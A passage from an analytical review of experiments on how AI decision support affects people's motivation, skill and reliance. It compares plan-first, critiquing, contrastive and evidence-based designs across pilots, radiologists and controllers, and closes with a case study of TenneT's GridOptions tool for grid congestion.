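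The result on skill is more useful for our purposes, but judging from the paper's statistics, only about 33 students contributed to it, apparently because the others went on to different conditions in a larger experiment. Students who had trained with partial automation detected defects about as well as those who had trained without AI, while those who had trained with full automation did worse. Passalacqua and colleagues describe the second round as simulating an AI failure, but the students knew the AI would be gone. The test therefore measured how well they worked alone, not whether they would notice an AI making mistakes.

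All these differences may also have arisen because the partial AI made mistakes and the full one did not, which gave students with the partial AI a reason to keep looking. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review 44 CVs each, some with AI that was about 99% accurate and others with AI that was about 85% or 75% accurate. On average, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less inclined to pick its recommended candidate automatically, which suggests that accuracy matters. To find out whether leaving the decision to people keeps them engaged, Passalacqua and colleagues would need to repeat their experiment with equally accurate AI in both versions.

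### Working alone after working with AI

Office workers often use AI for one task and do the next alone. Wu and colleagues studied this switch in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, in four studies with more than 3,500 participants in total. The tasks included drafting an email, writing a Facebook post and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for their first task and did the second without it (Fortune, 2025).

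*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, summarises the researchers' results. Performance reviews written with AI were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails written with AI were warmer. When people then moved to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI from the start.

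Motivation fell when people stopped using the AI, so the drop isn't evidence that they disliked working with it. It also doesn't establish that the AI left them worse off. Suppose participants rate their motivation out of 7. If AI users go from 5.0 to 4.45 while everyone else stays at 4.45, the AI made the first task more motivating, and working alone afterwards was as motivating as it would have been anyway. If AI users go from 4.5 to 4.0 while everyone else stays at 4.5, using the AI made the second task less motivating. Both are falls of 11%, but comparing the groups' actual ratings on the second task would distinguish them. It would also help to include people who keep the AI for both tasks, because if their motivation falls just as much, losing the AI can't be the reason.

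Wu and colleagues think that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that solo work seems dull by contrast. They suggest starting the day with demanding solo work and moving to AI-supported tasks later. If they are right, operators whose grid company schedules regular evenings of manual planning to preserve skills may enjoy that work less than they did before the AI arrived.

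Liu's experiments add behavioural evidence. Some participants solved a series of problems with an AI that would give them the answer, and others solved them without it. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems.

| Task | People analysed | Problems skipped after using AI | Problems skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% |
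| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a test before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 3, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. There, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways.

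Liu offers two explanations for giving up. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long, which is close to Wu and colleagues' idea of contrast. They may also never find out what they can manage alone. But the participants who had used AI had also practised less, so the last problems may have been harder for them. Their use of the skip button could therefore reflect a loss of either skill or motivation.

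### Keeping a say in the decision

Self-determination theory implies that an AI does less harm to motivation if it leaves people a choice. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) tested this with 274 online participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, such as a low battery or strong wind, and each time the participant had to pick a response quickly. The screen always listed six actions, of which the AI left one, two, four or all six available.

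Participants with only one available action inevitably made better decisions, because that action always worked. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than participants who had two or more, and these effects grew over the ten incidents. This suggests that showing a grid operator even a second workable plan might help. However, an operator can normally refuse a single recommendation, and these participants couldn't. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing choice, which is more drastic than recommending one option.

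Among participants with several available actions, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Autonomy may have improved their performance, but repeatedly saving the drone may instead have made them feel more in control.

Whether people contribute to the work may matter more than the stage at which they do so. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students were asked to write one story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT. One group could only approve or reject the AI's ideas and text. Another group devised the idea and outline and left the drafting to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout. Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied and expressed less pride in their stories than students in either of the other groups. Those two groups did not differ detectably in pride, and all three groups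 took about the same amount of time.

For a control room, the result on time is encouraging, because the usual argument for letting the AI lead is that it is faster. The result on satisfaction is weaker than it first appears, because Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how much their ratings had changed since the first day. People can also be satisfied with a way of working without being interested in the work.

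### When AI help raised motivation

The clearest gains in motivation come from education. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes a study in which Iranian students who learned English with ChatGPT's help became more motivated and wrote more accurately than a comparison group. In an eight-week study of Chinese university students, AI language tools raised motivation by increasing learners' sense of control and confidence and reducing their anxiety.

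In *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils who read about science with AI support gained more intrinsic motivation to read than pupils who did the usual activity. The AI gave them personal guidance and helped them understand the text. The study covered one year group in one school and did not randomly assign individual pupils, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) describes earlier findings on AI and learners' motivation as "mixed and inconclusive".

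In these cases, AI helped people with reading or writing they found difficult, but they still did the work themselves. A trainee grid operator struggling to choose among hundreds of switching combinations might benefit in the same way. An experienced controller is less anxious about the task and may gain little.

AI might also make work more interesting by removing its tedious parts. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, suggests that spending less time on searching, formatting and documentation could leave more time for creative thinking. It adds that employers may respond by expecting more output. If AI writes the shift report, an operator might use the spare half hour to explore tomorrow's plan, or might have to cover a second region. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, a study of employees, links working with AI to engagement through more meaningful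 work and greater confidence in one's own creativity. But people who already find their work meaningful may also make the best use of AI, so this link doesn't establish that AI caused the engagement.

### Optimizing for motivation as well as accuracy

*Optimizing Decision-Maker's Intrinsic Motivation for Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Buçinca, 2024) proposes making motivation a design goal, whereas designers usually assume that people will engage with AI support if it is good enough. Buçinca suspects that people dislike cognitive forcing because the pressure comes from outside. She therefore proposes supporting autonomy, by letting people choose which kind of explanation to see, as well as offering explanations that build competence. Because choosing every time would be tiresome, the software would learn which kinds help each person and list those first.

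The software that chose between recommendations and explanations was rewarded for a weighted mix of accuracy and learning. In principle, enjoyment could replace learning in that mix. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, recommendations score 0.80 for accuracy and 0.50 for enjoyment, while explanations alone score 0.74 and 0.65. The software should then choose explanations if the weight on enjoyment is above 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29. The calculation does not determine what that weight should be. A grid company would presumably set it close to zero on a live shift and higher in the simulator.

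There may be no trade-off between motivation and decision quality if motivated people also decide better, as Buçinca expects. Buçinca and colleagues trained software to personalise its help for accuracy and learning, not for enjoyment. In experiments, people enjoyed the task more with the personalised help that improved their results than with standard recommendations and explanations, but they may have enjoyed it because they were doing well.

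Motivation is harder to measure than accuracy. Software can check whether every decision was right, but operators can't be expected to fill in a questionnaire after each one. Buçinca suggests using substitutes, such as time spent on a decision, which may reflect engagement. However, an operator might also take longer because the display is confusing, so software rewarded for longer times could learn to choose confusing help.

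### How well the theory fits, and what happens at work

Self-determination theory correctly predicts that people feel less autonomous and find the task less meaningful when an AI decides for them. It predicts interest less well. In the snowshoe experiment, autonomy differed between the AI groups but intrinsic motivation did not. In Wu and colleagues' studies, people regained their sense of control when they went back to working alone, but their motivation fell.

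Defenders of the theory could reply that people lacked a sense of competence, since they may feel less capable without the AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that software engineering students described work they had left to AI as empty and hollow, and attributes this to a loss of both autonomy and competence. These explanations are reasonable, but a theory with three needs can explain many results after the fact. A stricter test would give all operators the same choices, show only some of them the results of their decisions, and predict in advance whose interest will last.

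The eight tutors' responses suggest what such a test might find. They rated their autonomy highly, but couldn't tell whether their comments on the AI's behaviour changed anything. One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues revised the AI's instructions in line with the tutors' comments and added features such as a filter for choosing which conversations to review. Afterwards, all but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the task and seeing its effects, but the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. A grid operator who explains why a plan is unsafe but never hears whether anyone used the explanation is in much the same position.

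People at work may also try to regain control. Faas, Bergs and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter data into an AI system and pass its decisions on to applicants. The officers began manipulating the data to influence the result. If operators at a grid company did this, the company would lose the accuracy it had bought the AI for.

These experiments provide very little evidence about the motivation of working people. The tutors were advanced students in a part-time job, the loan officers had no real decision to make, and Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters recorded whom they selected but not whether they enjoyed selecting. None of the experiments measured the intrinsic motivation of operators of safety-critical systems, such as grid controllers, pilots or endoscopists, before or after they began working with AI.

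## Experiments that set the person's own plan beside the machine's

Operators keep more influence over a decision if they start with their own plan. Making the plan also gives them practice and something to compare with the AI's plan. Researchers have tested several procedures based on this idea with pilots, radiologists, laboratory staff, air traffic controllers and online volunteers.

### Four procedures for one overload

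Suppose a power line will reach 108% of its limit tomorrow afternoon if the neighbouring line fails. The operator's usual remedy is to open the coupler at substation A, which pushes power onto the northern route. An AI could respond to this habit in four ways.

- Plan first: The operator enters the plan to open coupler A at 11:00. Only then does the screen show the AI's plan, which opens couplers B and C. The operator keeps one plan or combines them.
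- Critique: The operator enters the same plan and the AI checks it for faults. It might warn that one of the northern lines would reach 104% after a certain failure. It does not have to offer a plan of its own.
- Contrast: The operator enters nothing. The AI predicts that an operator would open coupler A, recommends B and C, and explains why A is the worse choice tomorrow, when wind farms will already be filling the northern route.
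- Evidence: The operator names A and B as options worth considering. For each, the AI lists the loadings, the switching actions and the other points for and against, and recommends neither.

Planning first and receiving a critique both require a complete plan, so the operator practises planning every evening. A contrastive explanation gives no such practice because it requires no plan, although it may correct a mistaken belief. A program that could not solve the problem itself can still critique a plan or list evidence, but the planning-first and contrastive-explanation procedures need an AI that finds good plans.

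### Pilots who received a route before making one

Airline pilots rerouting around storms have a task much like the grid operator's. They change an existing plan because of a forecast, and a computer can simulate the result. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 commercial pilots four flights with bad weather on or near the planned route. The pilots had 9,300 hours of airline flying on average. Ten of them, chosen at random, used each version of a planning program:

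- Sketching: The pilot built a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- On request: The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: The pilot had all these tools, but the computer also displayed a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

| Flight and outcome | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
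|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook: chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Portland to Northbrook: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: chose the computer's poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

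On the flight from Portland, the computer's route was reasonable, but most of the sketching group chose routes further from the storm. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so Layton and colleagues could trace the difference to a single waypoint. Pilots building the route leg by leg had to zoom in there and decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north. The enlarged map showed how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and pilots began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country and saw no problem.

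On the flight to San Antonio, this habit became a safety problem. The program treated the forecast as certain, and its default route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted that route, compared with one of the ten in the sketching group. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The evidence from Portland is much stronger, although no pilot chose a bad route in that case.

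The pilots who accepted the poor route had still thought about their choice. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction. Several considered going west, rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of that route, and returned to the computer's suggestion. They never examined the storms on either side of the suggested route as critically. Layton and colleagues therefore regard "overreliance" as too shallow a label. An interface that made these pilots pause or click before accepting would not obviously have helped, because they had already looked at alternatives.

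Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route would have. Another chose one waypoint at a time, never compared the directions as a whole, and ended up with the same dangerous route as the computer.

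A grid operator could make either kind of mistake. An optimiser that treats tomorrow's solar forecast as certain might produce a plan with a loading of 99%, and an operator who sees only the finished plan may not ask what happens if the sky clears earlier than forecast. An operator who builds the plan switch by switch is more likely to consider this, but may settle on two familiar couplers and miss a cheaper remedy elsewhere.

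A later paper from the same research group, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), reported on 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concluded that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate other solutions. If so, asking operators to think of alternatives after they have seen the AI's plan won't restore an independent view, because the plan has already shaped what they see as the problem.

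The sketching pilots never saw the computer's route, even afterwards, so the comparison shows the effect of an early suggestion but not whether a later one would have helped the pilots who missed the northern route. Layton and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the computer would display the best route on each side of the storm and leave the choice to the pilot. They expected this to make pilots look at the relevant data, but warned that people might fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one.

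### Radiologists who answer before seeing the AI

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. The AI flagged every finding it scored at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the flags and could change their answers.

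| Outcome | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The clearer findings are those the researchers expected radiologists to agree on, so the "right" answer is more trustworthy. Answering first seems to have reduced both the harm from wrong flags and the benefit from right ones. Both differences are small, and with so few radiologists, either could be due to chance.

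The best evidence that the flags swayed people comes from findings scored just above and just below the AI's threshold. An X-ray that the AI scores at 61% should look much like one it scores at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. Crossing the threshold raised the estimated chance that a radiologist would report the finding by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's output at once, and by 11 points among those who gave their own answer before seeing it. The difference between the groups is hard to attribute to chance.

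Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists. Their mistakes are more informative. The group that saw the AI's output immediately missed 16% of the findings that were present, the other group missed 17%, and the AI alone missed 18%. The AI's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms.

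The most important result for plan-first procedures is that people rarely changed their answers. The eight radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as their unaided ones. They often spent little time looking at the AI's output once it appeared, and they seem to have barely compared it with their own judgement.

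Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis is tiring, as any interruption is. They also cite work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing improved their results. A grid operator who has spent forty minutes on a switching plan might be even less willing to drop it than a radiologist who has spent three minutes on an X-ray, because the operator would lose more work.

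When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start wanted a second opinion from a colleague 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. The rates varied greatly between individuals, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, the difference counts against the hope that answering first makes people treat a conflicting answer as a warning.

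For critical findings, it hardly mattered whether radiologists saw the AI's flags before or after giving their own answer. They reported 67% of the critical findings that the AI flagged if they saw the flags at once, and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but a plausible reading is that experienced people form their own view of anything dangerous, whatever the AI flags. If so, a plan-first rule would mostly affect routine decisions.

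Whether the rule pays depends on how often the AI errs and what the errors cost. On the clearer findings, answering first lost 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad and *e* is the AI's error rate, the two balance when

2 × (1 − *e*) = 4 × *e*

which gives *e* = 1/3. Few companies would install an AI that is wrong a third of the time. But if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the right-hand side becomes 40 × *e* and the balance falls to about 5%. The estimates behind this are too rough to set a policy by. They do show why a grid company and a company reading routine X-rays could reasonably choose different procedures.

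Earlier experiments with non-experts also had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that answering first slightly improved predictions, while an earlier study by Fogliato detected no difference.

### Software that criticises instead of recommending

People who ignore a rival plan may pay more attention to a fault in their own. Critiquing systems take a person's partial or finished solution and comment on it. A program can recognise particular mistakes without being able to do the whole job, so these systems suit work in which nobody can write down everything the software would need to know, or in which experts refuse to hand over the decision.

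Guerlain and colleagues (1999) tested a critiquing system in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*. Their participants were blood-bank technologists, who identify the antibodies in a patient's blood to prevent dangerous transfusion reactions. They test the blood against a panel of red cells and rule out, one by one, the antibodies that don't fit the pattern of reactions. The software monitored these steps on screen and warned the technologists when they ruled out an antibody without good grounds or reached an answer that didn't fit the data.

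Technologists who received the critiques made significantly fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same program with the critiques switched off. The researchers also included one case beyond the program's competence, and the technologists with critiques did no worse on it than the others. This is encouraging compared with the pilots' experience with a different program, which mishandled uncertain forecasts. Because the technologists had worked through the case themselves, they had their own grounds for an answer when the program could not handle it. One case is weak evidence, though, and a different gap in the program's knowledge might have misled them.

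Unlike a plan-first procedure, a critique can point out a mistake at the step where it occurs. This timing may matter because the person has not yet built anything on the mistake, so accepting the critique means discarding little work. In the grid example, the simulator could flag the problem as soon as the operator opens coupler A, when they have spent two minutes on the idea.

The weakness of this design is that an operator who gets no objection may conclude that the plan is sound, when the software has merely failed to detect the fault. The same thing happened to the breast-screening readers who found fewer cancers when the AI had flagged nothing. A critiquing tool for switching plans should therefore list the failures it has simulated, so that the operator can see what it has not checked, such as voltages. It should also limit its objections, because an operator who gets five trivial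 warnings a night may stop reading them. Several of the veterinary radiologists complained about time spent looking for things that the AI had flagged but that they decided were not there.

### Controllers shown their own solutions

People might resist an AI's plan because it is worse than their own, or simply because it is different. Westin, Borst and Hilburn separated these explanations in experiments with air traffic controllers that form the background to *Strategic Conformance* (2016). The controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they faced the same conflicts, disguised so that they would not recognise them, and received advice that supposedly came from automation. Sometimes the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and sometimes it was a colleague's different but workable one.

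Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues'. The researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for a match between the machine's way of solving problems and the operator's. They propose it as a way to win acceptance for a new system, and present it as most useful when a company first introduces the system.

The finding makes any comparison of plans harder to interpret. If operators prefer the plan closest to their own habits, an AI that imitates those habits will seem trustworthy without being any more accurate, and acceptance will be a poor measure of whether their trust is appropriate. Such an AI will also teach them nothing new. The AI is most valuable when it proposes something the operator would never have tried, but operators are also most likely to reject those proposals.

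The controllers also rejected some of their own solutions, perhaps because they were suspicious of the automation or because they solved the same conflict differently on different days. The second possibility makes it less certain that an operator's first plan is really "their" plan. An operator who enters coupler A tonight might have entered coupler B on another night, and a procedure that makes them defend A could commit them to a passing idea.

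### Explaining the difference from the expected choice

None of this shows that people learn from comparing plans. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation produced no measurable learning. One possible reason is that an ordinary explanation justifies the AI's choice without addressing why the person chose differently. For example, "Opening B and C brings the loading down to 91%" may be true, but it does not explain what was wrong with the operator's choice of A.

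In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (CHI 2025), Buçinca and colleagues designed an explanation to fill that gap. Their system predicts the choice a person is likely to make and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who received explanations of the AI's choice alone. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

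This is the strongest result on learning among the four procedures, and people achieved it without entering a plan. In a control room, skipping that step would save time. The result suggests that people may learn from an account of their own error, which a critique also provides, rather than from the effort of committing to an answer.

The method depends on correctly predicting what the operator would do. An explanation of why coupler A is a poor choice helps an operator who was about to open it, but adds little for a colleague who had already noticed the wind forecast. Predictions should be easiest for common beginners' mistakes and hardest for experts, whose reasons vary more. Asking operators for their plans would remove the need to predict them. An experiment could compare the two approaches by showing one group how the machine's plan differs from their predicted plan, and another how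 it differs from the plan they had entered. The later test should include planning from scratch, since reading about differences between plans may teach people to judge plans but not to make them.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thinks designers should drop recommendations altogether. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that a recommendation with an explanation leaves people to accept or reject the machine's answer, which the explanation serves to defend. People who make difficult decisions well tend to form a few hypotheses and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. Miller's evaluative AI is meant to support that process. The person proposes a hypothesis, the machine supplies evidence for and against it, and the person decides which hypothesis to consider next.

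One way to express such evidence is as a weight:

weight = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that opening coupler A will prevent the overload, and past records show strong wind on 20% of the days when this worked and on 60% of the days when it didn't. A forecast of strong wind then has a weight of log (0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, which counts against coupler A. A positive weight would count in its favour, and a weight of zero would mean the wind forecast is irrelevant. The operator sees each weight separately and can discount one, for instance because a new cable has made the old records misleading.

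Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI*. They compared showing people evidence for each hypothesis with giving them a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. People who received the evidence decided more accurately and relied on the AI less than those who received recommendations, but under-reliance rose slightly. This is a better trade-off than in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, where cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy.

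Participants in an experiment like this choose from a short list of answers. A grid operator has to think of the options first, and a tool that responds only to the operator's hypotheses will never show the best combination if the operator doesn't propose it. The sketching pilots who flew south from Oakland had this problem, because they didn't propose the northern route, which the program would readily have calculated. Miller's design therefore works best when there are few possibilities or when the system supplies a varied shortlist. With a shortlist, however, the operator generates fewer of the options and gets less practice.

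### Time, emergencies and outcomes nobody measured

The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they planned first. But individual speeds varied so much that the true difference could be more than a minute in either direction. The radiologists also had to examine the X-ray under either procedure, whereas making a switching plan takes additional work. One pilot who sketched routes made six attempts before choosing one.

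The radiologists who answered first nevertheless felt slower. When asked whether the AI had increased their speed, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. The gap between the groups in how often they found the AI useful also widened, from under 10 percentage points in the first five images to about 30 in the last five. A grid company that judged a plan-first trial by its first week could therefore miss growing irritation. Operators who find it a nuisance to see the AI's plan after they have done the work may start entering a token plan to get past the screen.

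The procedure is hard to defend in an emergency. If a line can carry its overload for ten minutes and the operator spends eight making a plan, two remain for comparing it with the AI's and carrying one out. Layton and colleagues warned that searching for a plan unaided could use up valuable time and attention in urgent cases. Day-ahead planning allows more time, and an operator who worked through the next day's likely failures the evening before would have their own plan ready if one occurred. Having the software critique the operator's plan is also easier to fit into a short interval, provided it reports only faults that would make the plan unsafe.

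A company also need not require a plan for every decision. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer at once. Radiologists who disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding would then be asked to write down their reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion. This adds work where a mistake would be most serious. But only people who reject the AI's advice have to do that work, which could make it easier to agree with a wrong answer than to challenge it. Also asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements would remove that incentive to agree.

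The choice between these procedures would be easier if researchers had measured the same things.

| Experiment | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, flight planning | Route chosen, alternatives explored, information consulted |
| Guerlain and colleagues, blood bank | Errors with and without critiques |
| Fogliato and colleagues, X-rays | Agreement with right and wrong advice, accuracy, time, usefulness |
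| Westin and colleagues, air traffic control | Acceptance of advice |
| Buçinca and colleagues, contrastive explanations | Accuracy with help, later unaided decisions, intrinsic motivation |
| Le and colleagues, evaluative AI | Accuracy, reliance |

The experiments with professionals all measured decisions made during the session. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment were not told which answers were right, so they had little to learn from, and their ratings of the AI's usefulness do not measure their interest in the work. The one experiment that tested later decisions made without the machine did not require anyone to plan first. The argument that planning first keeps experienced operators in practice therefore still rests on the theory that people retain the skills they use.

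## A power-grid control room as a test of supportive design

TenneT's GridOptions was one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid company's control room. It shows operators several switching plans and leaves the choice to them. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of design on volunteers, so GridOptions offers a rare chance to see how professionals use it. TenneT has evaluated the tool with all its users, and researchers have proposed changes that would let operators test their own plans.

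### How the tool finds different plans

GridOptions covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, in an area where land is cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. Solar power has changed how electricity flows there, so operators intervene more often and run the grid closer to its limits. Across the Netherlands, congestion (more power than the lines can safely carry) has led to refused connections, postponed maintenance and higher redispatch costs.

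Viebahn and colleagues describe how the software searches the many possible combinations of switching actions:

1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout of the grid at every time step, using a simplified model of power flow. At most three couplers may be open, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day, because operators prefer not to switch often.
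3. It joins these layouts into plans for the whole day. For many different weightings of the goals, such as low loading and little switching, it finds the sequence with the lowest total cost.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, such as the one with the lowest loading and the one with the least switching. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. It recalculates these plans with the full simulator that the control room already uses, and displays the results.

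An example with invented numbers shows how step 3 produces different plans. Suppose the day has three periods and the grid starts in layout P, which would load the worst line to 80%, 98% and 82%. Layout Q would load it to 88%, 84% and 90%. Staying in P all day gives 80 + 98 + 82 = 260 penalty points. Using Q only in the middle period gives 80 + 84 + 82 = 246, plus a penalty for two switching actions. If each action adds 5 points, the total is 256 and switching is better. If each adds 10, the total is 266 and staying in P is better. The software tries many such weightings, so the operator can see both plans.

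Without step 4, the operator might get 20 small variations on one idea. Keeping the best plans for each set of substations resembles Layton and colleagues' proposal to show pilots the best route on each side of a storm. None of the steps uses machine learning, which Viebahn and colleagues mention only as a way to speed up later versions.

Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, enough to bring a line at 108% back under its limit. They also improved on the plans operators usually considered, although Viebahn and colleagues left the detailed comparison for a later article.

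In the first deployment, TenneT tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast instead of giving operators new plans every day. Calculating new plans took too long, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT planned to update the list less often than daily, for instance monthly, after going through the new plans with the operators. Seeing the same plans repeatedly may help operators learn when each one works. However, they also see fewer new ideas, and may come to recognise plans instead of judging them.

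### What the operator sees and does

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues recorded operators using GridOptions and divided their work into 20 steps (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, 2025). The operator opens the tool, chooses a forecast and looks at the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed. A table shows the highest loading for each hour and marks the problem hours in yellow or red. The operator then opens a more detailed table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

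The operator brings up the alternative plans only after deciding that the grid needs a remedy. They compare the plans in the same table, inspect the loadings of a promising one, and finally open a drawing of each substation that shows which switches to change.

This order leaves the diagnosis to the operator, who studies the overload before seeing any remedy. But none of the 20 steps requires the operator to think of a remedy, though some operators may do so anyway. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room, reports that operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement. If they form that judgement before opening the list of plans, they are already planning first without being told to.

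The recordings also give limited evidence of learning. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan involved. This shows that they remembered the plans, but not that they could explain why a plan works or find another when none of the listed plans works.

Operators still need that skill, as an incident in Koster's thesis shows. The load on one part of the grid rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator watched it and looked for a backup plan. At 120%, the operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the simulator, but neither was enough. Isolating a section of the grid removed the overload but left the grid less able to withstand another failure. The operator then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. The cause turned out to be a facility that had declared zero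 output but was producing 70 megawatts. GridOptions probably could not have warned of this, because it also works from forecasts.

### The 2025 evaluation

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions at the time took part in the evaluation. In separate sessions in the control room, each answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Three then returned for a second session, where they carried out a few larger tasks in their own way and rated the tool's usability and the workload.

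| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | 11 tasks, done with or without help |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Questionnaire on AI decision support |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Standard questionnaire with ten statements |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 | Standard ratings of effort, time pressure, frustration and so on |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 | Recordings |
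| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 | Recordings |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. This is good evidence that TenneT's senior operators could use the tool, since the study covered all of them.

The usability and workload scores are less representative because they come mainly from operators who found the tool easy. The researchers chose two operators who had done especially well on the tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and one who had done less well. Operators had also helped develop the tool, and two of the study's five authors worked at TenneT, so some operators may have been reluctant to criticise it.

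A workload score of zero is hard to interpret. It could mean that the display was very clear, that the tasks were easy, or that the operators did not have to think much. The last would be a concern, because operators learn and stay in practice by thinking. The score also can't go any lower, so a new design can't improve on it. If TenneT asked operators to enter their own plans, their workload would almost certainly rise, and a company that judged the new version by this measure would reject it, even though the added work is meant to keep operators thinking.

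The trust score of 69.2 does not show whether the operators' trust was appropriate, because the study didn't compare it with how often the plans were sound. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential.

Operators' initial caution seems reasonable. The tool's designers say that operators were used to software that only identified problems, and would not automatically trust software that also proposed solutions. The designers think operators accepted the tool because they were involved and could choose between plans, but there was no comparison group without these features.

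### No one tested a bad plan

The AI never gave the operators a poor suggestion, and the researchers did not measure learning or motivation. The researchers describe showing evidence for and against several options as a way to reduce over-reliance and under-reliance, but this claim comes from the idea of evaluative AI and has not been tested for GridOptions.

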